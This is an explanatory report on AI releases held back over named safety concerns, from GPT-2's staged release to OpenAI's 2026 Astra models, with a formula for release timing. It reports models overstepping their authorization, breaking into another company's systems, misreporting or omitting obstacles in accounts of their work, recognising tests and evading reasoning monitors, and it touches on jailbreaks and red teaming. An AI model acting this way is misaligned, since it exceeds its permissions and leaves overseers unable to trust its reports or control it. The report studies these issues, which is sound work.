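# AI releases held up by a named safety concern: what cleared them, how much time the fix saved, and what risk remained

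## How a named safety concern holds up an AI release

AI developers sometimes finish a model, or a feature built on one, and then withhold it from the public because of a safety problem. Often nobody outside the company hears of it. In some cases, the developer or a regulator publicly cites the problem as the reason for a delay, a limit or a withdrawal, and the product comes out later, once someone in authority has declared the problem dealt with. A *named concern* is a specific problem cited in this way, such as machine-written fake news or a synthetic voice that imitates a real person. The cases run from 2019, when OpenAI held back a text generator called GPT-2, to 2026, when it withheld a far more capable model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

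### What counts as a release

An AI model is built around a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. The developer can release the model by publishing its weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware download, run and alter it. It can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. It can also put the model into a consumer product or switch on a new feature in an existing one.

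*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that openness can be partial, since a developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data or training code.

The release route matters because it determines what the developer can do afterward. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still add a filter, close an account or turn off a feature, but it can't do any of this to copies of the weights that other people hold. How much caution a release needs also depends on how many people can use the model. Solaiman (2025) pointed out in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* that people may lack the computing power or a workable interface to use an open-weight model,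 while a closed model with a simple interface can reach many users, including some who intend harm.

### Who sets the gate and who opens it

A *release gate* is a condition, set by rule or by decision, that a developer must meet before making a model or feature available. The simplest gate is a judgment by the company's own managers that the product is not ready, as OpenAI's managers decided about GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it told users about its work. With this kind of gate, the people who set the bar also decide when a model has met it, and outsiders have little to check the decision against.

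Some developers have published the conditions under which they will hold back a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capability areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it introduces a new kind of threat, such as by enabling an expert to develop a dangerous novel pathogen. OpenAI may not deploy a High model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

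Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that would remain. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

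But the group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership appoints its members. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI commits to outside testing only where it judges the testing warranted and finds it available and feasible. Writing the process down makes it easier to understand, but the developer still decides whether to release.

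The developer can also change the rule that holds up a release. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published that August, said that only models scoring "medium" or below after safeguards could be released. OpenAI dropped that scale in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the change split safety experts. The change is smaller than it sounds, because both rules assess the model with its safeguards in place. The new rule replaces the score with a judgment of whether those safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI went further in the same revision by removing persuasion from the framework, on the ground that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Persuasion had been the highest of GPT-4o's four risk scores, at borderline medium.

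Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the 2025 version of its framework. By then, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that rating, the company's first at that level. Safety reviews can also hold up a model well before its public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

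A regulator is the only gatekeeper the developer does not appoint. It can order a company to stop offering a product in its territory and set terms for the product's return, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023. The regulator then judges whether the company has met the terms, and a company that doesn't meet them has to stay out of that market. Legislation also affects companies' own frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

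### Four forms of delay

In a *staged release*, the developer makes a model available in steps, by size, audience or feature. OpenAI released GPT-2 by size because it feared fake news and other misuse. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the full version to 5 November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals allowed time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI could also stop at each step. In August, it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but warned that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the August model could change the plan.

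A *test period before launch* is harder to see from outside, because the developer has usually promised no date. GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT, finished training in August 2022. OpenAI launched it on 14 March 2023, after months of testing it and training it to refuse harmful requests. In its system card, OpenAI describes that work as continuous from the end of training. OpenAI had not announced a launch date that it could miss, and some of those seven months would have gone into ordinary product work anyway.

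When a company postpones a launch, the original date is known, but companies seldom give only one reason for the delay. OpenAI demonstrated a fast, lifelike voice mode for ChatGPT in May 2024 and promised a small group of subscribers a trial in late June. On 25 June it put the trial off to July, with access for all paying subscribers to follow in the fall. *OpenAI delays rolling out its 'Voice Mode' to July* (Babu, 2024) reports three reasons. Only one was a safety concern: the model had to get better at detecting and refusing certain content. The other two were that the user experience needed work and the servers were not ready for millions of people.

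In a *withdrawal followed by relaunch*, users encounter the fault before the developer withdraws the feature. Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to generate images of people at the start of February 2024. Users received inaccurate and offensive images, and Google switched the feature off within about three weeks. It began restoring the feature in August 2024. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) announced both the pause and the condition for ending it: Google would improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on.

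One product can be held up in several of these ways. OpenAI postponed voice mode, then released it to different groups of users in stages. Google also staged its relaunch of pictures of people in Gemini, offering them first to paying users and only in English, according to its *New in Gemini* page.

### Fixes, reassessments and the tools behind them

A developer can clear a named safety concern through a fix or a reassessment. A *fix* is a change to the model, the product or its access rules that is meant to remove or reduce the concern. A *reassessment* finds the concern smaller than feared and leaves the model unchanged. In the standard example of a reassessment, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full version of GPT-2, which was the same model it had held back. A developer relying on a fix has to show that the change works, whereas one relying on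 a reassessment has to show that the absence of harm so far is evidence about future harm, even though the people most likely to cause harm may not yet have had the full model.

Four tools recur in these cases. One is *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. To test GPT-4o, the model behind the new voice mode, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages. They started on early versions of the model, while there was still time to act on what they found, and OpenAI turned some of their results into repeatable measurements.

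*Refusal training* changes the model itself. After the main training run, the developer trains the model on harmful requests, with a refusal as the correct answer, until it declines similar requests that were not in its training data. Users look for ways around the training, and a prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

A *classifier* is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs so that the surrounding system can block the unwanted ones without changing the main model. Engineers judge a classifier by its recall, the share of bad items it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged items that are bad. A classifier with high recall and low precision blocks most harmful use but also a lot of harmless use.

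A *system card* is the developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. For most releases it is the fullest evidence available to outsiders, but the developer has a commercial interest in the model it is reporting on.

A model that OpenAI has trained to refuse will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because it declines the questions, so its score is a poor measure of what someone with a good jailbreak could extract. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed and abandoned the practice. The company now measures capability on a version that almost never refuses, and assesses each safeguard separately. It still treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

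### What can remain after release

*Residual risk* is risk present after release. OpenAI's framework applies the phrase to severe harm that gets past the safeguards. A wider sense is more useful for comparing episodes, because many faults that matter to users kill nobody. It takes in three kinds of risk, and the examples here are invented:

- **The fix was incomplete.** A chatbot trained to refuse requests for burglary advice gives the advice when someone asks in Welsh.
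- **The fix caused a new fault.** A filter against drug recipes also blocks a nurse who asks about a safe dose of morphine.
- **Nobody had named the risk.** A company delays a picture generator over faked politicians, and after launch it turns out to copy living artists.

A developer can test whether a fix is complete by attacking it, and whether it caused new faults by running harmless requests through the changed system. But no test targets a risk that nobody has named, so a release can meet every condition set for it and still go wrong.

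A fourth possibility arises only after release, when the developer relaxes the restriction that secured it. Suppose an image tool launches with a ban on real faces, and eight months later the company lifts the ban because a rival never had one. The company then no longer offers the product it tested for launch. OpenAI's framework allows something similar. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it rigorously confirms this has happened, judges that the change adds no meaningful risk of severe harm overall, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer.

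*Time saved* is the difference between the actual release date and the date in a stated comparison case, such as a slower fix. Another comparison is the *waiver date*, the day the developer would have released with the concern still open. If that day would have come before the fix was ready, the fix delayed the release. A faster fix brings the release forward only if the concern was the *last blocker*, the condition the developer met last. If OpenAI had perfected voice mode's refusals in June 2024 but its servers had still been unready, the trial would have slipped anyway. For each episode, this report covers whether the fix brought the release forward and what risk remained afterward.

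## When fixing the concern brings the release forward

A fix that works makes a product safer, but it may also bring the release forward. Some people who fear what later AI systems could do don't see that as a gain. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, described this worry in November 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

### Dai's argument

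In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and government policymakers find it obvious or can at least understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Helping someone build a bioweapon is a legible problem, and Dai thinks most AI companies would hold back a model over it. Dai left examples of illegible problems out of the essay, expecting most readers to dismiss them, but published a separate list because so many readers asked.

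The argument has three premises:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while a problem they understand looks unsolved to them.
2. Solving that problem removes their reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner.
3. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, which hold nothing up because the people in charge don't see them.

Dai concludes that, for anyone mainly worried about human extinction or a similar catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has little value and may do harm. Dai thinks researchers would do better to make illegible problems legible, which is almost as good as solving them because leaders would then wait for a solution.

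Work on an illegible problem can therefore turn from helpful to harmful once somebody makes the problem legible, if other illegible problems remain. Dai advises researchers to change direction when that happens. One reader objected that legibility is a matter of degree, and that working on a half-understood problem is a good way to help other people understand it.

Dai was writing about AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, but the first two premises apply to any product behind a release gate, so ordinary launches can test them. The third is harder to test this way, because launching one chatbot a month earlier takes little time from anyone unless it leads rival companies to hurry. OpenAI asked forecasters to estimate that effect before it released GPT-4.

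Dai was surprised that nobody seemed to have written the argument down before. A commenter replied that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had made its core point in a 2023 talk about choosing what to work on. In the commenter's paraphrase, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies don't yet understand but will understand by the time they are about to deploy a dangerous system. If the commenter is right, Dai and more practically minded researchers agree on the logic but disagree about how much company leaders already understand and how much more they will understand before deployment.

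### Whether leaders wait

One reader called the first premise the "halt assumption" and doubted it, writing that unsolved problems were already visible and nobody powerful was halting anything. About a week after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another reader expected competition to push leaders into deploying even a system with a demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophe. A third said that since programs moved from discs to servers, software companies have made a habit of shipping early, letting users find the faults and patching them afterward.

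Dai answered the third reader by narrowing the claim from legible safety problems to "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". The conclusion follows for those problems, but the first premise is now true more or less by definition. That leaves the factual question of which problems hold up which releases, and for how long. The narrower version also gives researchers less guidance, since leaders may understand a problem and ship anyway.

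A longer objection in the same thread used the example of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was joining Anthropic. Dai's unease at that news had prompted the essay. The objector imagined Carlsmith working on the company's model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave. The objector thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down over a mediocre specification, so without Carlsmith the dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse specification. The objector also said that legible problems are easier to solve because researchers can often reproduce them in experiments. The most useful time to work on a danger may therefore be shortly before it becomes acute, when everyone can see it.

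GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because it overstepped its instructions and misreported its work, offers some evidence for the first premise. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, as soon as October 2026. Overstepping is also not simple to fix. According to CBS News, OpenAI's Saachi Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks, and said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at not giving up.

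A leading developer did hold back a product because of how the model behaved, which is much closer to Dai's subject than a late server. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it only gave up an upgrade for some weeks. The skeptics doubt that leading developers would give up far more than that, and this episode doesn't show whether they're right.

### What an earlier release does to hidden problems

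When a fix brings a release forward, it makes the hidden problems worse only if the lost time mattered more than what people learned from the fix. Paul Christiano has made roughly this case for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which he helped develop at OpenAI. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Critics blame RLHF for speeding up the AI race by making AI more commercially attractive.

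Dai reports the counterargument that solving a less legible problem sometimes requires solving a more legible one first. On this view, researchers may have to learn to control current models before they can control systems too advanced for people to check, and RLHF builds the knowledge and skill to control current models. Dai questions how strong this dependence is and how promising the existing plans for advanced systems are. Dai would also ask Christiano whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Much depends on how far the lessons of today's fixes apply to later models, and neither side has a measurement of that.

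Another commenter, named as JohnW in a later comment, worried less about release dates than about the fixes themselves. This commenter wrote that people who make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as the central example. Training on raters' approval teaches a model to avoid answers that look bad, but some harmful answers look fine, and those become harder to find once the obvious failures are gone. If so, a fix can add to the residual risk without changing the release date.

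The same commenter was suspicious of Dai's argument that a fix can lead to harm, because Dai was objecting to a plainly good change on the ground that other people would react badly to it. Dai replied that the standard case against making AI more capable has the same form, since the harm there also depends on somebody deploying the more capable system too early. One reader also noted that research on a legible problem sometimes shows that the defenses don't work, as with some studies of jailbreaks, and such results strengthen the case for waiting.

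### A formula for the release date

Dai's second premise holds in some circumstances and fails in others, and a short formula separates them:

**R = max(O, min(F, W))**

R is the release date, O is the day everything else is ready, F is the day the fix passes, and W is the waiver date, on which the developer would release with the concern still open. The concern stops blocking the release on the earlier of F and W. The release also has to wait for everything else, so R is the later of that day and O. If the developer would never release with the concern open, there is no W, and R is the later of O and F.

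If the rest of a product will be ready 60 days after someone names a safety concern, and the fix will be ready on day 90, then without a waiver the release comes on day 90. If the company adds staff and the fix passes on day 50, the release moves to day 60. Finishing the fix 40 days sooner brings the release forward by only 30 days, because the rest of the product isn't ready until ten days after the fix.

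If the company will wait at most 75 days (W = 75), the faster fix lets the product go out on day 60. With the slower fix, the product goes out unfixed on day 75, and users face the fault until day 90. The 30-day speed-up therefore brings the release forward by 15 days and also spares users 15 days of exposure to the fault.

If there is no waiver but the servers won't be ready until day 100, both versions of the fix are finished by then, so the faster one doesn't bring the release forward.

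The halt skeptics have a different situation in mind. If O is back at 60 and W is 40, the company would have shipped regardless, and the release comes on day 60 with either fix. The faster fix doesn't bring the release forward, but it spares users 30 days with the fault, and Dai's worry about early deployment doesn't arise. In general, taking a day off F moves the release by a day only while F is later than O and earlier than W. An illegible problem doesn't affect the release date, because nobody is holding the product for it.

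The formula leaves out the ways the three dates can affect one another. Moving engineers to the fix takes them off other work, which can push O back. Managers may also be willing to wait longer if they hear that the fix is nearly done, which pushes W back.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company whose AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. A regulator caps the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of human control. The final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research must halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to it, so the safety research takes at least 17.2 months.

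Under a cap, the length of the delay depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. A cap that delays release by a year at the productivity Gan assumes would delay it by 25 months at half that productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. Better safety research therefore brings the dangerous model's release forward, as Dai's second premise requires, because the model can't be released until it meets the cap. If the regulator instead fixes the shares of computing power that go to customers, safety and development, better safety research changes the risk but not the release dates.

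Gan also includes a limit on delay, set at 12 months in the scenario, representing the company's lead over a rival. Like W, it means waiting has to end at some point, but Gan treats it as a commitment to meet alongside the cap. If research is too slow to meet both, the regulator must relax one, improve the safety technology, or make the final model less dangerous.

The paper also bears on the third premise. More time helps only if safety research turns it into protection. If the research achieves nothing in the scenario, a rule that slows development by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company operates each dangerous model for longer. If early research yields less and its lessons fade as models change, a pause at the very start would have to last 35.5 months to satisfy the cap, compared with 17.2 months under Gan's standard assumptions. Dai and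 Christiano disagree about how well such lessons carry over. Gan's numbers rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

### Faster than what?

A claim that a fix sped up a release should include what the release is being compared with. Three comparison cases are useful: the company produces the fix more slowly, it never produces one, or nobody ever raises the concern. Suppose the rest of a product is ready on day 60 and the fix passes on day 90, so the company releases the product on day 90. A slower version of the fix would have taken until day 120. The table gives the release date in each comparison case, first for a company that would never waive the concern and then for one that would waive it on day 100.

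| Comparison case | Release date with no waiver | Release date with a waiver on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower fix | Day 120 | Day 100 |
| No fix at all | Never | Day 100 |
| Concern never raised | Day 60 | Day 60 |

With no waiver, the actual release comes 30 days earlier than it would have with the slower fix, but 30 days later than if nobody had raised the concern. An engineer who worked weekends to finish the fix will remember the release as early, while a product manager who had promised day 60 will remember it as late.

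Comparing a fix with no fix makes every fix look good, at least when the company would never have waived the concern, because without the fix the product would never have been released. If the company would have waived the concern on day 100, the fix brought the release forward by only ten days. Its larger effect was on safety, since the product would otherwise have gone on sale with the fault, and the fault would have remained.

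Dai's argument needs one of the first two comparisons, because it assumes that a problem exists and that leaders have noticed it. The argument is about what happens if researchers solve that problem sooner, later or not at all. Complaints that safety work holds products back usually rely on the third comparison, in which nobody raises the problem. But the fault is still there in that case, so the company releases on day 60 and may have to withdraw the product once users find out.

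After a withdrawal, the count starts on the day the feature goes offline. O may then be zero because the rest of the product was already running, and the fix is probably the last thing blocking the relaunch. O is later only if the company chooses to add other improvements before the relaunch.

### Evidence for the three dates

Companies rarely publish O, F or W, so outsiders have to infer them. Announced dates help with O, but they only show what a company expected at the time, and products are also delayed for ordinary reasons. The October date for GPT-6.1 Astra is even weaker evidence because it comes from a newspaper's account of internal plans.

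A company's other stated reasons for a delay help show whether it could have met the announced date. OpenAI gave two reasons besides refusals for postponing ChatGPT's voice mode, so the trial evidently would not have been ready by late June even without the work on refusals. We can't attribute the whole delay to refusals without knowing which of the three problems OpenAI dealt with last.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the launch nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. If GPT-6.2 Astra counts as the replacement, it came 17 to 47 days later than an October release would have. But OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and had only recently resumed after cutting the models off from the internet. OpenAI's *Introducing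 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better results on demanding tasks from less output text. The new model therefore included more than repairs to GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults, and any part of the work could have set the release date.

The best evidence for F would be a dated test result and the score the model needed. Launch results are a poor substitute, as GPT-6.2 Astra again shows. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of the model's system card, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models resemble GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But they are more likely to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. Misleading reports were one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

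OpenAI made that comparison with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may still report more honestly than the one OpenAI withheld. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company was investigating the cause of the omissions when it released the new model. The model may have met a standard that allows some omissions, or OpenAI may have released it with part of the concern unresolved, in which case the release date reflects W more than F. The published results are consistent with both explanations.

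The tests may also be becoming less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Passing a test is weaker evidence that a fix works if the model can recognize the test. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and infers that an unchanged score means safety has worsened, but the scores alone don't show that.

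W is the hardest of the three to establish, because no company has a reason to announce how long it will wait. But each day a company holds back an otherwise finished product over a concern shows that W is later than that day. If GPT-6.1 Astra was ready in October apart from its two faults, OpenAI's waiver date was later than October. Written rules that allow release with a concern unresolved also provide some evidence about W, though they seldom include a date.

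A company has more to lose by waiting when its rivals release models. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI claimed the model had beaten Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a benchmark of professional work. OpenAI had a motive to hurry, but that doesn't show that it did, and it had already passed up the planned October release while facing the same competition. Stronger evidence would be a company dropping a condition for release soon after a competitor launched without meeting it.

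Restrictions at launch show what the company gave up to release the rest. In one of OpenAI's tests on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits on riskier cybersecurity requests. Infobae reports that the company admits these limits obstruct some legitimate research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. A more precise safeguard might have avoided that loss, but it would probably have taken longer to build. A blunt restriction often means an earlier F, but it leaves legitimate users with a less useful model. These limits dealt with cyberattacks, so they are not evidence that OpenAI had fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

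### A separate date for each audience

A limited release has no single R, because employees, vetted testers and the public can each receive the model on a different day, after different checks. Before OpenAI widened its own staff's use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, it tested the model's behavior, improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that watches the models' tasks and can stop them. Those steps are part of the F for employees. The tighter cybersecurity limits are part of the F for paying subscribers, who received the model in November without some of its abilities and whose release date for those abilities was still to come.

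W can also differ between audiences, because a company may accept a fault among 200 testers that it wouldn't accept among millions of customers. O can differ too, because a small group needs fewer servers. Suppose a company can serve its testers from day 40 and finishes vetting them on day 55, while the public version is ready on day 60 and its fix passes on day 90. With no waiver for either group, R is 55 for the testers and 90 for the public. A headline that gives day 55 as the release date is 35 days too early for almost everyone who wanted the product.

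## Release after evidence that the danger was smaller than feared: GPT-2 and gpt-oss

OpenAI has twice held back a model's weights over a safety concern and then published them after deciding that the danger was smaller than it had feared. It did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025. OpenAI assessed GPT-2's risk mostly by watching what people did with smaller versions and by asking outside researchers to study the full model. For gpt-oss, it trained the model to be dangerous to see how dangerous it could get.

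### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had shared and others had upvoted. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, introduced a version with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any opening in a matching style, sometimes for more than a page. OpenAI said in the same post that it would not release that version because it feared people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing.

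People already did all of these things by hand, but OpenAI worried that automation would make them cheap. GPT-2 still had obvious weaknesses. It sometimes described fires burning under water or changed the subject abruptly, and users usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. On technical subjects it could do much worse.

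But users could improve GPT-2 for a particular purpose by *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and got a model that wrote reviews to match a given star rating. Someone who wanted fake reviews, or propaganda in a particular style, could do the same with their own examples.

OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, calling the decision an experiment and admitting that it wasn't sure it was right. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but did not commit to releasing more. In May, it announced a plan to release the larger versions in steps. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes that plan as a revision of OpenAI's earlier position.

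The table lists the four releases with the credibility scores that Cornell University researchers collected for the three larger versions. In its early posts, OpenAI gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but these are the same models.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Cornell credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
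| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

The Stanford-led report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the small first release as an attempt to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI used some of that time to share the unreleased versions with four research partners. Cornell studied how easily machine-written disinformation persuades people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognize GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned.

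In Cornell's first results, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement.

In November, OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the credibility scores. The full model scored only 0.19 points above the August version, which was already public, and OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It was therefore asking how much danger the full model would add to that of the versions already released. The August version had scored 0.65 points above the May version, so the total increase from May to the full model was 0.84 points.

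The scores also leave out part of the original concern, because they measure how believable readers find a text but not how many bad texts a spammer has to throw away first. OpenAI had said in May that the full model produced coherent text more easily than the 355-million version. If the full model also needed fewer tries than the August version, producing a fake article would have taken less work, even if the finished articles were equally believable.

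The Middlebury researchers showed that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI had feared. They fine-tuned versions of it on four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and produced synthetic propaganda for each. Detection software was inaccurate on this text, though it could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. Their work showed that extremists could use the model, but not that any had.

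OpenAI's main evidence was that it knew of no misuse of GPT-2. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but it had found no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. It could not monitor copies of the weights on other people's computers, so it would learn of misuse only if somebody talked about it or recognized the output.

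Detecting the model's output remained an unsolved problem. OpenAI had written in May that research on detection, among other subjects, would help give it the confidence to publish larger models. In August it estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector it published in November detected about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI said was not good enough to use alone.

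The difference between 95% and 99.9% accuracy matters more than it appears to because most text is written by people. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 articles and that a detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It catches 95 of the machine-written articles but also flags 495 human ones, so only about one in six flagged articles is machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it flags about 10 human articles, and about ten in eleven flagged articles are machine-written.

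OpenAI also found that larger models' text was harder to classify, and it expected the problem to grow. Publishing the detector helped researchers, but it also gave anyone trying to evade detection something to practice against. The detection problem was therefore still unsolved when OpenAI released the full model. The lack of known misuse is weaker evidence that the danger was small, because careful users would have been hard to catch. Once the full model was public, a propagandist could run it on their own computer and leave very little evidence of misuse.

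### Replication and the date of the final release

OpenAI knew from the start that other researchers could build their own GPT-2. In February it argued that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. By May it thought many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version, and it gave this as one reason for releasing that version. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

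Several of these developers also limited what they released. Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model it had. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, their news-writing model, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding. In August, OpenAI said that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full GPT-2's size.

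Other developers released larger language models between August and November. OpenAI acknowledged this but said it had kept to its "original staged release plan" to give the field a complete example of the process. OpenAI had not announced that plan until May, so it was original only in a loose sense, but the November release did fit the timetable OpenAI had given in August.

By this account, the schedule set the final date. The findings gave OpenAI no reason to abandon it, and OpenAI did not move sooner when rivals released larger models. Those releases suggest that the last part of the delay protected people less than the first part had, though they don't prove that the full GPT-2 had become harmless, because a larger model isn't always a better one. By that stage of the delay, OpenAI said it was keeping to the schedule because of the example this would set.

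Replication limits how long a delay can be useful. Once a comparable model is public, anyone who wants to misuse one can download it, and only the developer still waiting is disadvantaged by the delay. In the timing formula, rivals' releases tend to make the waiver date earlier. Unusually, OpenAI kept waiting with GPT-2 even after it saw comparable models released.

Critics had thought much earlier that the delay was pointless. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers dismissed it as a publicity stunt, while others considered it a smart precaution. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release did little good for work that others could copy so easily, though it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the gradual approach, which his own institute had adopted for Grover, but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

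Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built an open replica of GPT-2, made the more serious charge that withholding the model slowed work on defenses more than it slowed replication. Cohen argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text they had written themselves. OpenAI's results partly support this, since its detectors became more accurate when it trained them on the larger models' output. But in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each of the four model sizes under each of its generation settings, so researchers could study the full model's writing six months before they could download the model.

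Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the episode as a way to create historical examples for later decisions about more powerful AI. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry group that included OpenAI, called it a useful experiment. Both defenses could hold even if GPT-2 was not very dangerous and OpenAI enjoyed the attention.

### The two postponements of gpt-oss

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model for more than five years. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports that the company released the weights of two models on 5 August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single high-end AI chip, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

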